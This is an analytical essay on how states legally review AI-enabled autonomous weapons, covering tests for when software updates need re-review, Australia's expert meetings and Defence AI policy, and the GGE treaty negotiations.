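The manufacturer can truthfully advertise an improvement of two percentage points. Over the farmland, the update finds three more tanks but mistakes twenty more tractors for tanks, so overall accuracy falls. With these error rates, the update raises accuracy wherever there are fewer than three tractors per tank, but it triples the danger to each farmer regardless of that ratio.

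The extra tanks do not offset the extra tractors in law either. Proportionality concerns incidental harm, whereas firing at a tractor in the belief that it is a tank raises the question of whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. The update might still pass a new review if 3% meets the state's standard of compliance or if the army keeps the drone away from farmland, but someone has to make that decision, and the overall score is not enough to base it on.

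The size of a code change does not show whether a weapon needs another review. Engineers can make the software detect more tanks, but also mislabel more other objects as tanks, by lowering the score at which it labels an object a tank. This may mean editing a single number.

States and scholars have proposed several tests for deciding which modifications require a new legal review. In a 2016 statement that Buchan quotes, the UK Ministry of Defence promised further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The ICRC requires a new review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. At a GGE consultation in June 2024, it had already urged states to focus on such modifications, according to Varella's *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (2024).

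Buchan asks whether the change is "material". Cyber defence software that used to work only inside a state's own networks needs a new review once it can pursue the enemy into theirs, while an AI-enabled drone that engineers have made lighter to save fuel does not. The tractor update falls somewhere between these two easy cases. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose a similar test in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). They take it from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, which calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that do not alter operational effects.

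The US Army's rule applies when soldiers modify a weapon already in service. The original legal opinion lapses if the modification substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, as Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

The table below applies these tests to the tractor update and to a second update that finds more tanks and mistakes fewer tractors for them. The answers are interpretations of the tests, and a government lawyer could dispute several of them.

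| Test | New review needed if | Tractor update | Update that only reduces errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | use or capability changes at all | Yes | Yes |
| ICRC | function or effects change | Yes | Yes |
| Buchan | the change is material | Probably | Unclear |
| US Army | intended use or anticipated effects change substantially | Arguable | Probably not |
| McFarland and Assaad | risk to civilians grows or changes in kind | Yes | No |

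McFarland and Assaad designed their test for machine learning, but it also works for software updates, and it doesn't delay a change that makes civilians safer. It saves less work than it appears to, because it removes only the legal opinion at the end. Someone still has to try the update on tractors, buses and whatever else the drone will see before anyone can say that it only reduces errors.

Sanders and Copeland are more concerned with who should do the review. They would send small operational changes to a field review that builds on earlier reviews, and significant changes, such as the introduction of machine learning, to the strategic level of government. This division is practical, but it could misdirect the tractor update, which looks small to an engineer and will reach the right reviewers only if somebody notices its effect on tractors.

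Buchan disagrees with Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, because he thinks the focus on material changes rules out any duty to review AI systems continuously throughout their lives. The practical difference is narrower than it sounds, since a state can find out whether a change is material only by monitoring the weapon, and monitoring is most of what Copeland's governance stage involves.

### Tyres on tanks

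McKee and Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous weapon no longer recognise them as military objectives. Engineers can update the software, but the enemy keeps changing its methods, so a fix may be useful only if it arrives within hours. McKee and Colclough see the same cycle of rapid innovation in Ukraine.

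Under the ICRC's test, the fix needs a new review because it changes how the weapon selects targets. It might not need one under the US Army's test, because the intended use is still to destroy tanks and the fix arguably just restores the effects that the first review approved. McKee and Colclough leave the question open and suggest that the Army decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires another review.

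The danger is that a model updated to detect tanks under tyres may also start to mistake other things under tyres for tanks, such as silage, which farmers commonly cover with sheets held down by old tyres. A hurried test could easily miss this. If the true error rate on such objects has risen from 1% to 3%, a trial with 100 images still has about a one in five chance of showing no more than one mistake.

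A central office in the US Army now conducts these reviews, and McKee and Colclough call it a single point of failure that cannot keep up. They suggest that unit lawyers draft preliminary reviews, or that headquarters approve a base system and let lawyers in the theatre of operations review modifications to it. They also propose a faster central board that would use AI to help sort urgent cases. Vestner and Borgesano suggest a possible model for reviewing AI in Germany, where cyber tools are reviewed alongside operational planning.

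Moving the decision closer to the front speeds up approval but does not produce test results. Buchan's doubts about reviewing complex AI on the battlefield apply here too. The base-review proposal would best address them if headquarters did the slow work beforehand. It could assemble a large test set of civilian objects, including difficult ones such as silage heaps, and decide the highest error rate it will accept for each. Engineers could then test the update against the whole set in a few hours, and the lawyer in the theatre would compare the results with those limits. An update that exceeded a limit or added a new type of target would go back to headquarters.

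The scenario is also less urgent than it seems, at least for civilians, because the old software misses tanks but has not become more dangerous to farmers. The force can lawfully keep using it while the tests run, and can have a person confirm any target that only the new version recognises. Human confirmation requires a working link between the drone and its operator, and the risk of jamming is a large part of the reason for making drones autonomous. If the enemy jams the link, the commander has to choose between software that misses the tanks and an update that nobody has properly tested.

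## Guidance on good practice, and its use in Australia

Defence ministries have had few examples to follow when reviewing autonomous weapons. In March 2024, Copeland wrote for the Lieber Institute that many states had called for a voluntary exchange of best practices, but that until shortly before then no state had publicly disclosed how it reviewed AWS. The Queensland group began with states' public submissions to the GGE.

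### From ten years of submissions to 30 elements

Rosie Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja collected all the written submissions that states made to the GGE from 2013 to 2023, and some from other participants such as the ICRC and the European Union. Sanders and Cavdarski summarise the work in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The submissions fell into six themes: the nature of the duty to review, the standards for reviewing AWS, the relationship between reviews and other regulation, transparency, the modifications that call for a new review, and the independence of reviewers. The researchers drew 18 practical points for discussion from these.

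They found that states had hardly developed their positions on legal reviews over the ten years, even on what seemed to be established facts about how reviews work. Submissions are weak evidence of practice, because diplomats write them to persuade other delegations, and a state that reviews its weapons in secret may submit nothing.

The 18 points were the starting point for an expert meeting that the ADF held in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023. Government reviewers, academics and people from industry refined them and expanded the list to 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice". A year later, Sanders and Cavdarski called the list "nascent" and hoped it would gain authority as more states helped to draft it.

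The participants also identified where autonomy makes existing methods harder to apply. A reviewer needs more information about context than usual, and has to decide where the review stops and the ordinary legal advice given to a commander begins. If a drone's surroundings change partway through its deployment, for example, either the review or that advice might have to address the change. The participants also listed deciding which modifications require another review as a challenge, so the elements had no agreed test to start from. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, the meeting concluded that more transparency and information-sharing were the key to getting all states to conduct reviews.

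In its 2023 consensus report, which another Lieber Institute post quotes, the GGE called on states to assess whether AWS are "capable of being used in conformity" with international law. It advised reviewers to consider a system's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets. Those factors overlap with the functional review, but the test is the traditional one. A drone that identifies targets reliably only over open desert is "capable" of lawful use, but the reviewer still has to decide how to address its use in towns.

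### The later meetings

The ADF's Directorate of Operations and International Law held a second Sydney meeting in April 2024, chaired by Copeland. Experts came from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. The report's summary in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024) describes an emerging community of "like-minded" states and practitioners. Russia and Israel, both on Jevglevskaja's list of states that review weapons, did not take part. Agreement within such a group could improve its members' reviews, but it might not reveal much about what other military powers would accept.

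Government experts spent the first day explaining their national practices. Later discussions covered shared definitions, the security of AWS, the role of industry, and the difference between legal review as a process and as an outcome. This difference matters for software because a review understood as a process has to continue for as long as engineers keep changing the weapon. If the review is only the signed opinion, an army could rely on one that predates recent updates.

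The participants also worked on the elements of good practice, which the organisers kept separate from the meeting report. On 23 August 2024 Australia submitted to the GGE a working paper on its expert meetings, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The third meeting took place in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. According to the summary of *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, governments again presented their national practices, and the participants discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting reviews.

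| Meeting | Convened by | Report written by |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, March 2023 | ADF | Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja and Sanders |
| Sydney, April 2024 | ADF | Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Jevglevskaja and Goussac |
| Geneva, March 2025 | Australian Government, with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security | Copeland and Liivoja |

It is unclear whether the good practices have been completed. The University of Queensland lists all three meeting reports among Liivoja's publications but no final version, though a government or the institute could have issued one without naming him as an author. The 30 elements of 2023 were suggestions from an expert meeting, and reviewers do not have to follow them unless the law already requires the same thing.

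### What Australia does

According to the Parliament of Australia, Defence (the Department of Defence and the ADF) told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that it reviews "new and materially modified" weapons, means and methods of warfare before acquisition and operational use. It also undertakes not to deploy a weapon system that it cannot use lawfully. Reviewing only material modifications is close to Buchan's test, but awkward cases, such as the tractor update, still require judgement.

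Legal officers have more detailed instructions in an internal ADF guide. Copeland reported in March 2024 that the ADF had recently revised it. Part I contains definitions, an overview of the process and the responsibilities of those involved. Parts II and III are new. Part II explains the traditional review and Australia's obligations under international law. Part III uses the functional review to add further analysis for emerging technology, including AWS. The ADF planned to trial the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months.

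That trial should have ended between March 2025 and March 2026, but it is unclear what the ADF learned from it or whether Part III is now permanent. The most useful result would be a comparison of the restrictions two legal officers recommended for the same drone, given the same test data. If their recommendations differed, the method would need clearer standards. The ADF would also learn how often manufacturers could supply the data that the functional review requires.

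In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published a general policy on AI, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (copyright 2025). The policy acknowledges Australia's duty under Article 36. Staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system. The advice determines whether a review is necessary and at what stage or stages of the technology's life.

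The rule brings lawyers in early, as Copeland's informative stage would, but it depends on staff recognising a weapon system. People buying software that maps roads might not consider whether it is part of one, and engineers who later add vehicle recognition might not either. A broader instruction to consider legal obligations at every stage may cover such cases. The policy contains no test for modifications and mentions neither the functional review nor the ADF's guide. It also exempts Australia's signals intelligence and cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which follows its own AI framework. The exemption does not affect Article 36, which binds Australia as a state.

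Other parts of the policy could help reviewers. At each stage, a named Accountable Officer is responsible for an AI capability, and must document its risks and limitations and communicate them before handing it on. For the drone that works poorly in smoke, that record would show who knew about the 30-metre limit. The Accountable Officer must also make sure that the form of human control suits the system and that its users are adequately trained.

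The policy is harder to apply to weapons that learn during operations. It requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be "traceable", and The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* questions how that will work for systems designed to learn in the field. EW is electronic warfare, in which both sides keep changing their signals. Retraining systems centrally would ease the problem, because engineers could keep a record of each version, but a force that has to respond to a new jamming signal within minutes may not be able to wait for a retrained system.

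### How much came from the research

Most of the publicly known features of Australian practice could have come from several sources. The instruction to involve lawyers during study and development follows the wording of Article 36, and the ICRC also recommends reviewing modified weapons. According to its text, the AI policy implements Australia's commitments under three international documents on military AI from 2023 and 2024. Its list of related documents does not include the Queensland group's publications or the expert meetings.

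The functional review is much better evidence of influence. Copeland proposed it in his doctoral thesis, and the ADF's guide adopted it. The idea very probably passed from his research into the guide, but he belonged to both the ADF and the Queensland group, so his military work may equally have shaped the thesis. In that case, the research partly records what ADF lawyers already thought.

The meetings show a close exchange between the group and the government. So does the November 2024 launch of Copeland's book, where Australia's ambassador for arms control was due to give the opening remarks, according to the podcast that the University of Queensland group started. This evidence does not show that any particular publication led Defence to change a rule. To check that, an outsider would have to compare successive versions of the guide with the articles, but the guide is internal. The meeting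 reports also do not independently confirm that the group's approach works, because the ADF convened the Sydney meetings and members of the group helped write the reports.

The group has also criticised Defence. In its submission to the parliamentary inquiry, it called Defence's policy on AI "confused and convoluted". It asked for more public consultation and more openness about who was responsible for the policy, and suggested that Defence work with Australia's allies to take a more active part in regulating autonomy. The 2026 policy partly addresses the concern about responsibility by providing for Accountable Officers and giving a Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre the task of governing the use of AI. It makes no provision for public consultation. The policy cites the inquiry in a footnote, so the officials who wrote it knew of the inquiry, but the group's complaint may not have been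 the reason for the change.

### A review that outsiders cannot check

The inquiry, which examined Defence's annual report for 2022–23, held its hearing on AI in March 2024. Liivoja defended existing IHL as a "sufficient foundational basis" for regulating military AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission accepted that Article 36 reviews were a critical safeguard, but objected that they "lack both transparency and accountability". States do not have to disclose the results of these reviews.

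In its own submission, the Australian Human Rights Commission tried to establish whether the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine under development for the ADF, would be an autonomous weapon. Defence's announcement mentioned "various payloads" and the delivery of "underwater effects", which the Commission pointed out could mean either that the submarine would carry out attacks or that it would deliver equipment. With so little information, outsiders cannot tell whether the vessel is a weapon, and so cannot judge whether the state reviewed it properly.

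The subcommittee agreed with Liivoja and strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its review obligations when developing, modifying, acquiring and deploying capabilities. It also wanted test and evaluation frameworks that could verify systems before they entered service. Its concluding comments did not address the Commission's complaint about secrecy. Liivoja's evidence concerned whether the law covers new technology, but a state with adequate law can still apply it badly without the public knowing.

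Australia has good reasons to keep some results secret. If it disclosed that its drone could not identify targets beyond 30 metres in smoke, an enemy would know to light fires. But that does not justify hiding the method, because the ADF could publish its guide, or at least most of Part III, without revealing what any particular weapon can do. Copeland's public outline of the guide is already a small step towards publishing it.

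Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General could ask about Australia's Article 36 reviews. The AI policy lists them among the bodies that oversee Defence, but gives none of those bodies the specific task of checking the reviews. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, describes stronger arrangements that it studied with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. They include publishing some results or procedures, having independent bodies enforce compliance, and automatically starting another review when new evidence of harm appears. Automatic re-review would suit Kwik's case of the misread clothing.

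### National reviews and a new treaty

The campaign group welcomes better reviews but considers them insufficient for autonomous weapons. It wants a multilateral agreement that sets clear boundaries for all states. The lack of a common standard strengthens its argument. Two states could review the same drone in good faith, obtain the same error rate in tests and reach opposite conclusions about using it in a town. Better procedures alone would not make them agree.

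Some governments have nonetheless used reviews as an argument against new rules. The Human Rights Commission says Australia was reluctant to regulate autonomous weapons in the past, apparently in part because it was confident in existing reviews. In 2018 the foreign minister called a pre-emptive ban "premature". Australia's position later softened, and in November 2023 it voted for a UN resolution stressing the urgent need to address concerns about these weapons. This history is relevant to the expert meetings because a government that relies on reviews has an interest in showing that they work for autonomous weapons.

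The Queensland group responds to the campaigners by arguing that a treaty would not replace reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski explain in their Lieber Institute post that a state that joined a new treaty would need some form of legal review to determine whether each of its systems was prohibited. They add that reviews are not a complete solution.

This is correct, but it shows only that reviews are necessary, which is compatible with the campaigners' claim that they are not enough. A treaty might make reviews easier. If it banned autonomous weapons that target people, a reviewer could reject a drone designed to do so without first deciding what error rate was acceptable. But a treaty would not make states review their weapons. Only about one in ten parties to the Protocol is known to do so, and a new prohibition would also depend on these reviews unless the treaty included its own system of verification.

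States in the GGE are already drafting rules that combine limits on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) with legal reviews. The group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contains limits such as confining the systems to a defined perimeter. It also provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews before deployment and, as applicable, throughout a system's life. It encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions, which could exclude most of what an outsider would want to know.

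On 21 November 2026 a conference of the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the conference decides by consensus and that opposition from states including the United States and Russia prevented it from opening treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing IHL covers the technology. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

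The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The parties will not decide whether the text should be binding until the GGE has drafted it. Reviewers would apply a binding prohibition in the second step of the traditional review, where a weapon can fail outright. A state could apply a non-binding text as national policy in the fourth step, or leave it out.
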